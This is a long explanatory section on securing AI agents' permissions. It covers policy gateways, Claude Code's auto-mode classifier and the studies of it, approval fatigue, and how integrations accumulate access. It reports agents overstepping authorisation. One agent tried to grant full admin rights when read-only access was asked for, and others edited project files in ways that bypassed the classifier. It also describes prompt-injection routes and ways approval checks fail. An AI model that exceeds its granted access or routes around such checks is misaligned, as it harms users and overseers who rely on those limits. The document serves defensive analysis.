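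The tests differed in their tasks and in which harms they covered, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. For example, Millstone and colleagues counted a failure whenever protected data reached the model, even if no attacker received it. Each system's developers also ran its tests, using simulated services or small sets of tasks.

The fall from 79.1% to 60.9% doesn't take into account that some of the requests agents fulfilled without the gateway involved reading or revealing protected data. Millstone and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent did the permitted work without reading or revealing such data. By that measure, the gateway improved results by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). A company that cares about leaks should probably give this figure more weight, although employees will mostly notice that more of their requests fail.

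CapScope's small downside is harder to interpret, because repairing a short Python program needs a predictable set of files and commands, which a model can list in advance fairly easily. A request such as "find out why complaints have doubled" would be a much harder test.

### Rules that are too strict or too loose

Even the shop's three rules contain mistakes. A customer who ordered as a guest with another email address would fail the ownership test, so the assistant couldn't look up her order. If the order system records postage separately from the price, rule 2 would block a full refund that includes postage. The advantage of refusing by default is that staff would soon notice both problems.

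Mistakes that make a rule too loose are harder to find than mistakes that make it too strict. If rule 2 had left out the words "earlier refunds", the assistant could propose £24 for the same kettle three times, and each proposal would pass. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make errors when they write rules by hand. Progent includes tools that check the form of the rules and find overlapping conditions, but these tools can't detect a missing condition, such as the one on earlier refunds.

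Refusing by default doesn't protect against a rule that allows too much. The shop can look for such rules by replaying last month's calls through the new rules, along with calls that should fail, such as a third refund on the same order. It could also run the new rules for a week in a mode that logs refusals without enforcing them, as long as the old rules stay in force.

Having a model generate the rules for each task saves people much of the writing, but it gives the model another chance to make mistakes. A sensible division is for people to write the few rules that protect money and private data, and for a model to narrow the remaining permissions to suit the request. The model's mistakes then can't exceed the limits people set.

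### Permitted calls that are still wrong

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Their example is text that makes an agent favour the attacker's product among several valid choices. If the shop's buyer asks the assistant to order the best kettle under £20 from an approved supplier, a planted review could determine which kettle it picks, and every argument in the order would still pass the rules. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers, so the same review could distort a recommendation that involves no tool call.

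A permitted command can do more than its name suggests. If CapScope allows an agent to run a project's tests, an attacker's code may run with them. CapScope's command tool also allows standard search programs, which can read files outside the folders that the agent's file-reading tool is allowed to open. *Authority Is Not a String* acknowledges both gaps and recommends also running commands in an isolated environment.

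Filtering what the model sees doesn't prevent every leak either. In Millstone and colleagues' tests, four final answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had reconstructed from other information, though the value itself had never reached the model. In another trial, the agent used the number of records left after filtering to infer something about the hidden ones. The shop's gateway could leak in the same way if it told the assistant that it had hidden two orders from a search for one customer's name.

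Calls that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable total. A hundred refunds of £15 might each pass rule 2, so the shop could add a daily limit of £300. The gateway would then need a reliable running total that the assistant can't change. It would also have to process refunds one at a time, or reserve the money for each one before allowing it. Otherwise, two £15 refunds could arrive together when the total is £285, and both would pass, bringing the total to £315.

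---

*Note for the editor, not part of the section: CaMeL gets only a brief mention, without results. The three pages that cover it (S1, S2 and S4) came from a search made after the original paper was refused with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, so I did not use them. "Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?" is missing because no page for it was supplied.*

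## Human approval and automated approval

When the shop's rules can't settle whether a tool call should run, the gateway can escalate it to a member of staff through an approval prompt, a request to allow one proposed action before it runs. She can add knowledge that the rules lack. For example, she may remember that another customer sent the same photograph of a cracked lid last month. With coding assistants, the missing knowledge is usually about intent, since only the person who asked for old files to be deleted knows which ones she meant.

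The prompt adds this knowledge only if she reads it and can tell from it what the action will do.

### Approval fatigue

People who get many approval prompts tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. In its original mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

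Most commands are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. It doesn't prove that users trust the assistant either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Some users also avoid approval prompts by writing broad allow rules or turning the prompts off.

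Even an attentive user may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and prompts that didn't make the effect clear in 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Reports like these can't establish how often review works, because people seldom report damage that a prompt prevented. Measuring that requires testing reviewers with actions they ought to refuse.

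### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each tool call. Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

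In the first version, according to Anthropic, read-only tools and calls covered by the user's narrower allow rules ran without a check. So did edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, went to the two-stage classifier. The first stage gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged a call, the second stage reasoned about the call before deciding.

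The second stage reduced wrongly blocked calls from 8.5% to 0.4% in a sample of 10,000 calls by Anthropic's employees. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the results of its tools. A misled assistant therefore can't argue for a bad command, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If the assistant asks to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the assistant looked up from one it invented.

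When an action is blocked, the assistant receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Unlike a fixed policy check, the classifier can take into account what the user probably meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared project.

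### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not that it was measuring how they handled approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

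The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would have stopped six more dangerous commands, but it would also have brought back all the prompts. The testers seem to have been worse than usual at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They caught only about 5% of these, compared with 13.6% overall, though six commands is a small number to draw conclusions from.

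Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to everyone who reviews an assistant's work. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions, so someone independent should repeat the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer might look harder at a command that could delete her company's database. The study deliberately used clearly dangerous commands, which probably suits a classifier with a list of dangerous operations to look for. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked.

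Still, even if engineers did three times as well on their own projects, they would miss more than half of such commands.

### Real sessions and planted instructions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

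Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had little left to stop. Results from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, are better evidence that an automated check helps. Automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

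Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks aimed at the classifier itself. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, which makes the improvement more convincing.

In response to these results, Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour. He also notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation. He gives the hard case of a software package whose instructions require the assistant to download files with a program that actually steals data before running the tests. He isn't sure any version of auto mode could stop that, and would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

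### Ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the first version of auto mode and found that it missed far more. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches or stored files, or restart services. The requests weren't attacks, but the assistant could easily do too much when carrying them out. One request was to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs had very similar names.

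The assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected something the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

Many actions never reached the classifier, which was part of the problem. When the assistant couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project's list of stored files instead. Auto mode allowed edits inside the project without checking them, and 51 of the unauthorised actions were made this way.

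The classifier also did poorly on the actions it checked. It allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 legitimate ones (31.9%). Overall, the assistant completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode, slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Their test environment also lacked some of the usual commands, which pushed the assistant towards editing files. They used a language model to grade the actions, though a person agreed with it on 44 of 50. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, partly by giving it more information about the project it protects.

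The two sets of results are fairly consistent. The 1,053 testers saw commands that almost any reader would see as dangerous, whereas cancelling job 4819 looks ordinary and is wrong only because the user meant job 4812. The classifier seems much better at recognising a dangerous kind of action than at working out whether the user authorised a particular one. The user knows which job she meant, so asking her should help most in cases like this. However, Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so their results can't show whether she would notice the wrong number in an approval prompt.

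### Asking less often

One response to approval fatigue is to ask only about the riskier actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches everything until she reaches a certain number of prompts and then gets worse:

```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, prompts so far − capacity))
```

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 prompts catches every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by a coding assistant. Asking the reviewer about every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while asking about only the riskiest 64% of the actions let through 42%. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by making the assistant request dozens of harmless actions before the malicious one.

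This result comes from a simulation and, as Turan says, follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. That assumption is reasonable, but the simulation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes at the start, which is unrealistic. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so fatigue can explain only a small part of their failures.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the effect of showing people fewer approval prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions. For another group, a model approved eight actions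 and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far.

The group that saw every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, the group with fewer prompts blocked 53.9%, and a third group, which wrote standing rules in advance, blocked fewer than either. Asking less often didn't improve decisions here, although participants took only about 11 minutes on average and may not have had time to get tired. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a team can't judge its approval process by asking staff how confident they feel.

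People blocked far more in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, which may have helped. But the two studies tested very different actions, and some of Yan's were things a user might welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt for a single step may leave out the information that shows the step is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason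 to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
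| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt stated that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last step only reorganised those facts, and its effect was uncertain, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8.

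Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as a short description. The extra time is manageable for five refunds a day but probably not for 200 shell commands. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers got far more practice at refusing than they would on a normal working day. They still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best prompts.

The shop could apply this to refunds over £20 by replacing a prompt such as "Allow refund of £24?" with one that shows what the customer paid, any earlier refunds and her photograph, all from the shop's own records.

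### Prompts compared with plans

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans and are willing to push back on them. Users may reject a plan because they'd prefer a different approach, and nobody counted how many of the plans were dangerous, so the gap doesn't measure how well people detect harm.

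Asking a user to approve a whole plan makes sense, because she can compare it with what she wanted. Suppose an employee asks a shop's AI assistant to deal with the morning's complaints. The assistant could send her 16 separate prompts, or one list with 12 refunds totalling £410, three replies and a cancelled order. Nobody asked for the cancellation, and she would probably notice it sooner in the list than in the 14th prompt.

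A plan leaves out details that the assistant fills in later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. If the plan says "refund the damaged kettle" and the assistant later mistakenly enters £240, the approval won't prevent the error, but a policy check on the amount would. The plan can also become outdated if the assistant reads something new while carrying it out.

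*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview of the plan and a separate confirmation before any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. It also favours actions that people can undo, such as saving a draft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priotities* (2026) notes that approval of every action is already under strain, and points to plan review and the flagging of irreversible actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking for confirmation after an irreversible step as "notification rather than control".

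For the shop, this would mean one approval prompt for the morning's list and another before an email goes to the whole mailing list, with none for reading orders or saving drafts. None of these studies tested that combination, which is inferred from their separate findings, but it puts the prompts where a mistake would do the most harm.

### The dispute over constant human review

US officials disagreed about human review at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

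The evidence supports Rojas's doubts about approving every step. If agencies ask a tired employee to approve hundreds of prompts, they can say a human was in the loop but may get little protection. His alternative depends on the restricted privileges, though, since monitoring often comes too late. Phogat's position is stronger for irreversible decisions, especially at an agency that handles sensitive law enforcement data. "In the loop" could also mean approving a plan or a final result, in which case the two officials may disagree less than they seemed to.

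Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on, although its own study found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those people were testers clicking through prompts in somebody else's project, which is a different job from examining one planned change to a system you run. Anthropic had earlier conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Neither study measured how well such careful people do.

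A team can measure how often its own reviewers miss errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it catches them. The shop could occasionally add a false refund proposal, for an order already refunded in full, and set the executor never to pay it. If staff approve most of these proposals, the shop should send them fewer proposals or show them more about each one, and lower the amount the executor can pay in the meantime.

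## How permissions grow as integrations are added

A member of staff who is tired of approval prompts may click "don't ask again" when approving a single action, and the assistant then keeps the permission after the task is over. Assistants also gain permissions in several other ways, usually because somebody makes a reasonable decision about a single tool or account. A year later, the shop's assistant may have far more access than anyone would have agreed to at the start.

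### Credentials left over from a pilot

Suppose a developer at the shop tries out an assistant for two weeks. She gives it her own access token, because a separate account would take a week to arrange, and the token covers every order, the catalogue and the website's files. The trial goes well, so the shop starts using the assistant for real work. It keeps the same token because switching to a narrower one might break something. The assistant now runs overnight with nobody watching, although it has the same access it had when the developer watched every run.

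Software can also pass a pilot's credential on to operations added later. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, an operation in GitHub Agentic Workflows uses its own token if it has one. Otherwise it uses a token shared by all safe outputs, then one for the whole workflow, and finally a default. If the developer sets a broad token for the whole workflow during the trial, any operation added later will use it unless someone supplies a more specific one. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for mid-March announced a similar convenience for GitHub Apps, which give software its own identity. An author can configure the app once for the safe outputs, the tool servers and other parts of the workflow. This saves repetition, but it also makes it easier to use one broad credential for all of them.

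### "Don't ask again"

Claude Code users can save an allow rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a permission prompt. The rule is a standing permission because it stays in a settings file after the task ends. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule by June 2026.

Many of these rules permit much more than they seem to. A developer who keeps having to approve her tests might write `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts Python. Both of these commands match it:

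```
python run_tests.py
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('orders')"
```

One runs her tests, and the other deletes a folder called `orders`. A Python program can also start any other program, so Anthropic considers such rules essentially the same as allowing every shell command.

Anthropic's figures don't all have the same base:

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 49.5% have written a shell allow rule | Active command-line users |
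| 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python | Unclear: active users, or only those who wrote a rule |
| 62% have turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users, with no further definition |
| 25% start with permission checks off | Interactive sessions, so frequent users count many times |

If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, then 48% of active users allow nearly anything, and hardly anyone who writes a rule sticks to narrow ones. If they are shares of the people who wrote a rule, about 24% of active users allow nearly anything. Anthropic also says "that share" is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, most likely meaning the 49.5%, though this isn't clear.

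Anthropic published these figures in an announcement promoting auto mode, so it had a reason to make manual settings look lax. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Rights that come from the user

An assistant that works through an employee's account gains new permissions whenever the employee does. If a shop's buyer takes over payroll for a month, her assistant can read the payroll too, and it keeps that access until someone withdraws hers. A record of changes to the assistant would not include this new access, because the assistant's own settings have not changed.

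Employees often keep access to folders from previous roles, which does limited harm while they have no reason to look there. An assistant that searches everything it can reach may open those folders on the first day it is used.

Some employees can also grant access to others, and an assistant may inherit that power. Anthropic describes an internal case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier blocked the grant because it was much broader than the request.

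### Tools that a vendor adds

A vendor can add tools to an integration after a company has approved it. Under MCP, the assistant's software requests a list of tools from the vendor's server and may pass the whole list to the model. Suppose the shop connects a courier's server so that its assistant can track parcels, and six months later the courier adds a tool for redirecting parcels to a new address. Unless the shop has restricted the list, the assistant can call that tool the next time it connects. The courier's system should reject the call if the shop's credential covers only tracking, but it will redirect the parcel if the credential covers the whole account.

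GitHub recommends listing the permitted tools by name instead of using the wildcard that permits all of them. A new tool then can't be used until someone adds its name. But the list doesn't protect against changes in what an existing tool does. To control those changes, GitHub recommends fixing the version of a tool server's software, so that it changes only when someone chooses to install an update. This works for software that the shop runs itself, but the courier can change the software on its own server at any time.

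### Agents that start other agents

An agent may start a second agent, called a sub-agent, to handle part of its work. The easiest way to build this is to give the sub-agent its parent's tools and credentials. If the shop's refund assistant started a sub-agent to translate one complaint, that sub-agent could then also look up orders and propose refunds. Each sub-agent also reads text of its own, which creates another opportunity for prompt injection.

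The second agent can also have more access than the one that starts it. In March 2026 GitHub added a safe output that lets one workflow call another, and each workflow has its own permissions. Suppose an agent reads bug reports from strangers, and the only action it can take is to start a second workflow, which can propose code changes. A stranger who misleads the agent can't make it change code directly, but might get it to pass bad instructions to the second workflow. Someone who reads only the first workflow's permissions would miss this risk.

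### GitHub's growing list of safe outputs

GitHub's documentation is an unusually clear record of growth because it lists the safe outputs that a workflow's author can allow. The December 2025 list has 10 built-in operations and the 24 November 2026 list has 53, not counting the few that only report a problem or record that there was nothing to do. An undated version from between those dates has 29.

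| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in operations | 10 | 53 |
| Merging a pull request | No | Yes, as an experimental feature with policy checks |
| Approving a workflow run that is waiting for permission | No | Yes |
| Starting other workflows | No | Yes |
| Writing to Jira, Linear or Azure DevOps, which track work outside GitHub's own system | No | Yes, through 13 operations |
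| Labels that one run can add by default | 3 | Up to 50 |

The last row shows that an operation can grow without changing its name. Its default limit rose from three labels to five calls with up to ten labels each, so an author who never set a limit would presumably get the larger one after an upgrade.

GitHub once presented agents' inability to merge pull requests as a safeguard. In its early security guide, it wrote that GitHub Actions "cannot approve or merge PRs", and in its announcement of the technical preview, from around February 2026, it promised that pull requests are "never merged automatically". Even in December, the safeguard depended partly on settings. GitHub told people whose agents couldn't open pull requests to enable "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests". An administrator who only wanted agents to create pull requests had to allow approval as well.

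As proposed in April, the merge operation would refuse to merge anything into a project's default branch, according to an unofficial copy of the proposal, GitHub's *Add gated merge-pull-request safe-output with policy-driven merge enforcement* (2026). If the released version kept that rule, an agent couldn't use the operation to publish the shop's announcements, because the website rebuilds from the main branch.

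Permission to approve workflow runs may deserve more attention than permission to merge. GitHub can hold a run until a maintainer approves it, for instance when a newcomer's pull request would run unfamiliar code on the project's machines. If an agent can approve such runs and also reads the newcomer's description of the change, the newcomer could use that description to persuade the agent to approve the run, bypassing the maintainer's review.

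Adding an integration now takes less effort. Connecting Jira used to require a custom job, and now it takes a few lines of settings and a token. A longer list doesn't give any particular agent more permissions, since an author still has to allow nearly every operation. The list also doesn't show everything that was possible in 2025, because authors could already write their own operations. The December documentation includes examples that post to Slack and deploy an application to production. GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* gives a later example that adds comments in Notion, a note-taking service.

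GitHub has also added restrictions, such as a requirement in its specification for a separate credential for each outside service. But the new operations differ in how tightly they confine the agent. For Linear, the author's settings determine which existing issue the agent may comment on or change. For Jira, the agent chooses the project or issue itself, and the documented settings only limit the number of requests and offer a preview mode. An author who wants to confine the agent to one Jira project apparently must use the Jira account and its token to do so.

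### Counting paths between integrations

People usually approve integrations one at a time, but data can move from any source an assistant reads to any destination it writes to. If every source can reach every destination, then:

```
paths = readable sources × writable destinations
```

Suppose the buyer has her own assistant. It reads six sources, all maintained by staff: the catalogue, stock levels, sales figures, agreed supplier prices, delivery dates and staff notes. It writes to two destinations, a purchasing spreadsheet and the staff chat. That makes 6 × 2 = 12 paths from a source to a destination, and none of them leaves the shop.

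She then connects her mailbox so that the assistant can read suppliers' messages and reply to them. The mailbox is both a source and a destination, so there are now 7 × 3 = 21 paths:

| From | To | Paths | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six existing sources | The spreadsheet and staff chat | 12 | None |
| The six existing sources | Outgoing mail | 6 | The assistant sends agreed prices to an outsider |
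| Incoming mail | The spreadsheet and staff chat | 2 | A stranger's text influences an order or misleads staff |
| Incoming mail | Outgoing mail | 1 | The assistant forwards one supplier's offer to a competitor |

The mail provider's consent page covers whether the assistant may read and send mail, but not whether it may send supplier prices outside the shop, because the provider doesn't know about the price list. The person who let the assistant read the prices in March couldn't have considered this either, because the assistant had no mail connection then. Both decisions may have been sensible, but nobody decided whether the assistant should have the six new paths out of the shop.

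The number of paths grows faster than the number of permissions. Eight permissions made 12 paths, and ten make 21. Adding another source would now create three new paths, compared with two before the mailbox was added. A team should therefore check combinations as part of its review before granting a new permission.

Splitting the connector lets the assistant read mail without being able to send it. The assistant then has 7 × 2 = 14 paths, and still none that leads directly outside. If the buyer only needs summaries of suppliers' messages, read access is enough, and it adds two paths instead of nine.

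The number of paths is only a rough guide to risk. A path from delivery dates to the spreadsheet is much less risky than one from supplier prices to outgoing mail. Some paths also take more than one step. If another assistant reads the staff chat and can post on the website, the price list could reach the public through the chat, a route that neither assistant's count includes.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

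The worst combination is Willison's lethal trifecta, which made GitLost possible: private data, text from strangers and a way out. The stranger's text supplies the instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outside channel delivers it. If one is missing, some danger remains, but stealing data this way becomes much harder:

| What the assistant lacks | What can still go wrong |
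|---|---|
| Private data | A stranger makes it send spam or insults, but it has no secrets to reveal |
| Text from strangers | It leaks data by mistake, or because an employee tells it to |
| A way out | A stranger's text distorts its advice to staff, but the stranger receives nothing |

Mail needs so much care because incoming messages are private and can come from anyone, and outgoing messages can reach anyone. A connector that reads and sends mail can therefore complete the trifecta even if the assistant has no other tools.

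More often, the three are added separately, and the last one may look minor. GitHub advises new users to begin with "low-risk outputs such as comments, drafts, or reports". A comment is low-risk if the agent reads only public files, but in GitLost a comment exposed a private file.

Data can leave an assistant without a tool for sending it, as the attacks that used images showed. A team that counts only writable destinations will miss this, so web search and page-fetching tools belong in both columns, as sources and as destinations.

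Some automated checks now take the destination into account. Anthropic has given auto mode's classifier information on whether a code repository is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one repository can be a leak in another. This catches some dangerous paths at the last step, but a classifier can miss others, so removing one of the three parts is more reliable where the job allows it.

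### Skills that cause harm only together

Combinations can also go wrong when no stranger plants an instruction. Many agents use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for a particular job. Companies that check skills before installing them tend to check each one alone. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested what these individual checks miss.

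In their main test, each of 150 cases paired a skill that only looks for things with one that acts on them. The researchers ran each case five times on each of nine models in a simulated environment. A trial counted as harmful if the agent used the acting skill on something the other skill had found, in a way that crossed a safety boundary.

| What the agent had | Average rate of harm |
|---|---|
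| Only the skill that finds things | 0% |
| Only the skill that acts | 1.4% |
| Both, with an ordinary request | 33.6% |
| Both, with a request to use them together | 35.9% |

The low rates for single skills are partly due to the scoring, since an agent with one skill can hardly both find something and act on it. The 33.6% rate is more informative because the ordinary request didn't tell the agent to combine the skills. Adding that instruction raised the rate by only about two points.

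The rate varied widely between models. With the ordinary request, it was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. It was 4.4% for GPT-5.4 but 48.1% for the newer GPT-5.5, so a company can't assume that a combination will stay safe after it upgrades the model.

In another test, agents running on five models installed a harmful skill in 1.1% of trials by default and in 83.9% after a harmless-looking review skill had endorsed it. With the endorsement, the rate was 25.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 100% for two other models. The installed skill was harmful by itself, so this test is about misplaced trust. The result is still a problem for anyone who adds a security-checking skill and expects it to make the agent more careful.

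A third test measured whether agents treat advice as permission. Ten models approved an average of 15.7% of risky requests when the surrounding text was unrelated, 27.0% when it was relevant to the request, and 34.0% when another skill had also offered an assessment that sounded like approval but wasn't. Most of the rise came from the relevant text alone, though two models became more cautious when they saw that text. This test is therefore weaker evidence that combining skills causes the problem.

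Xie and colleagues also give a formula that connects this to path counting. The risk of one path, *r*, is the chance that the agent follows it multiplied by the chance that following it does harm. For *N* paths with the same average risk, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is roughly:

```
total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N
```

If each of the buyer's paths had a hypothetical 1% chance of causing harm over a year, the chance of at least one causing harm would be about 11% with 12 paths and about 19% with 21. This calculation treats the paths as independent, but Xie and colleagues don't claim that real failures are independent. For example, one planted email could exploit several paths at once.

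Checking skills one at a time is still worthwhile. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier study that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of real-world skills, and many of those would be dangerous even on their own.

### Removing permissions

People rarely ask a company to take permissions away from an assistant, because an unnecessary permission causes no trouble until something goes wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "capability ratchet" in agents that create their own tools, where a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the collection. Companies can treat integrations similarly, so someone has to be responsible for routinely removing permissions the assistant doesn't need.

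The job starts with an inventory. The shop's might include these entries:

| Permission | Owner | Reason | Last used | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders in open refund cases | Head of customer service | Checking refund requests | Today | When each case closes |
| Read agreed supplier prices | Buyer | Monthly price comparison | Three weeks ago | 31 March |
| Send mail from the buyer's account | Buyer | Trial of automatic delivery reminders | Five months ago | No date |
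| Redirect parcels | Nobody | Arrived with the courier's update | Never | No date |

The last two entries are the obvious ones to remove. The shop should build the inventory from the systems that issue credentials as well as from what staff remember, because it most needs to find the permissions people have forgotten. The inventory should include saved allow rules and the tools each connector currently offers.

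GitHub attaches a hidden marker to the issues, pull requests and comments that agentic workflows create, and an organisation can search for it across all its repositories. This can reveal workflows that nobody remembers setting up. The search won't find workflows that only read, and custom operations don't add the marker unless their authors include it.

Each permission needs a named owner who can explain why the assistant has it. When the owner leaves or changes jobs, someone else should take over the permission or the shop should withdraw it. A department makes a poor owner because each member can assume that another is checking.

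When access has an expiry date, it ends unless someone renews it. A GitHub workflow's author can set it to stop seven days after compilation, which would suit a pilot, though recompiling it for an unrelated change may restart the seven days. GitHub also recommends replacing access tokens regularly. That limits how long a stolen token works, but a new token with the same scopes gives the assistant the same access. The shop should ask for fewer scopes each time it replaces a token.

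The shop can find unused rights by comparing the assistant's permissions with its activity logs. A right the assistant hasn't used for three months is a good candidate for removal, unless it is needed for yearly work such as stocktaking. A recently used right may still be unnecessary, since models sometimes use a powerful tool when an ordinary one would do. The shop can disable a doubtful right for a few weeks before deleting it, so that staff can restore it quickly if something breaks.

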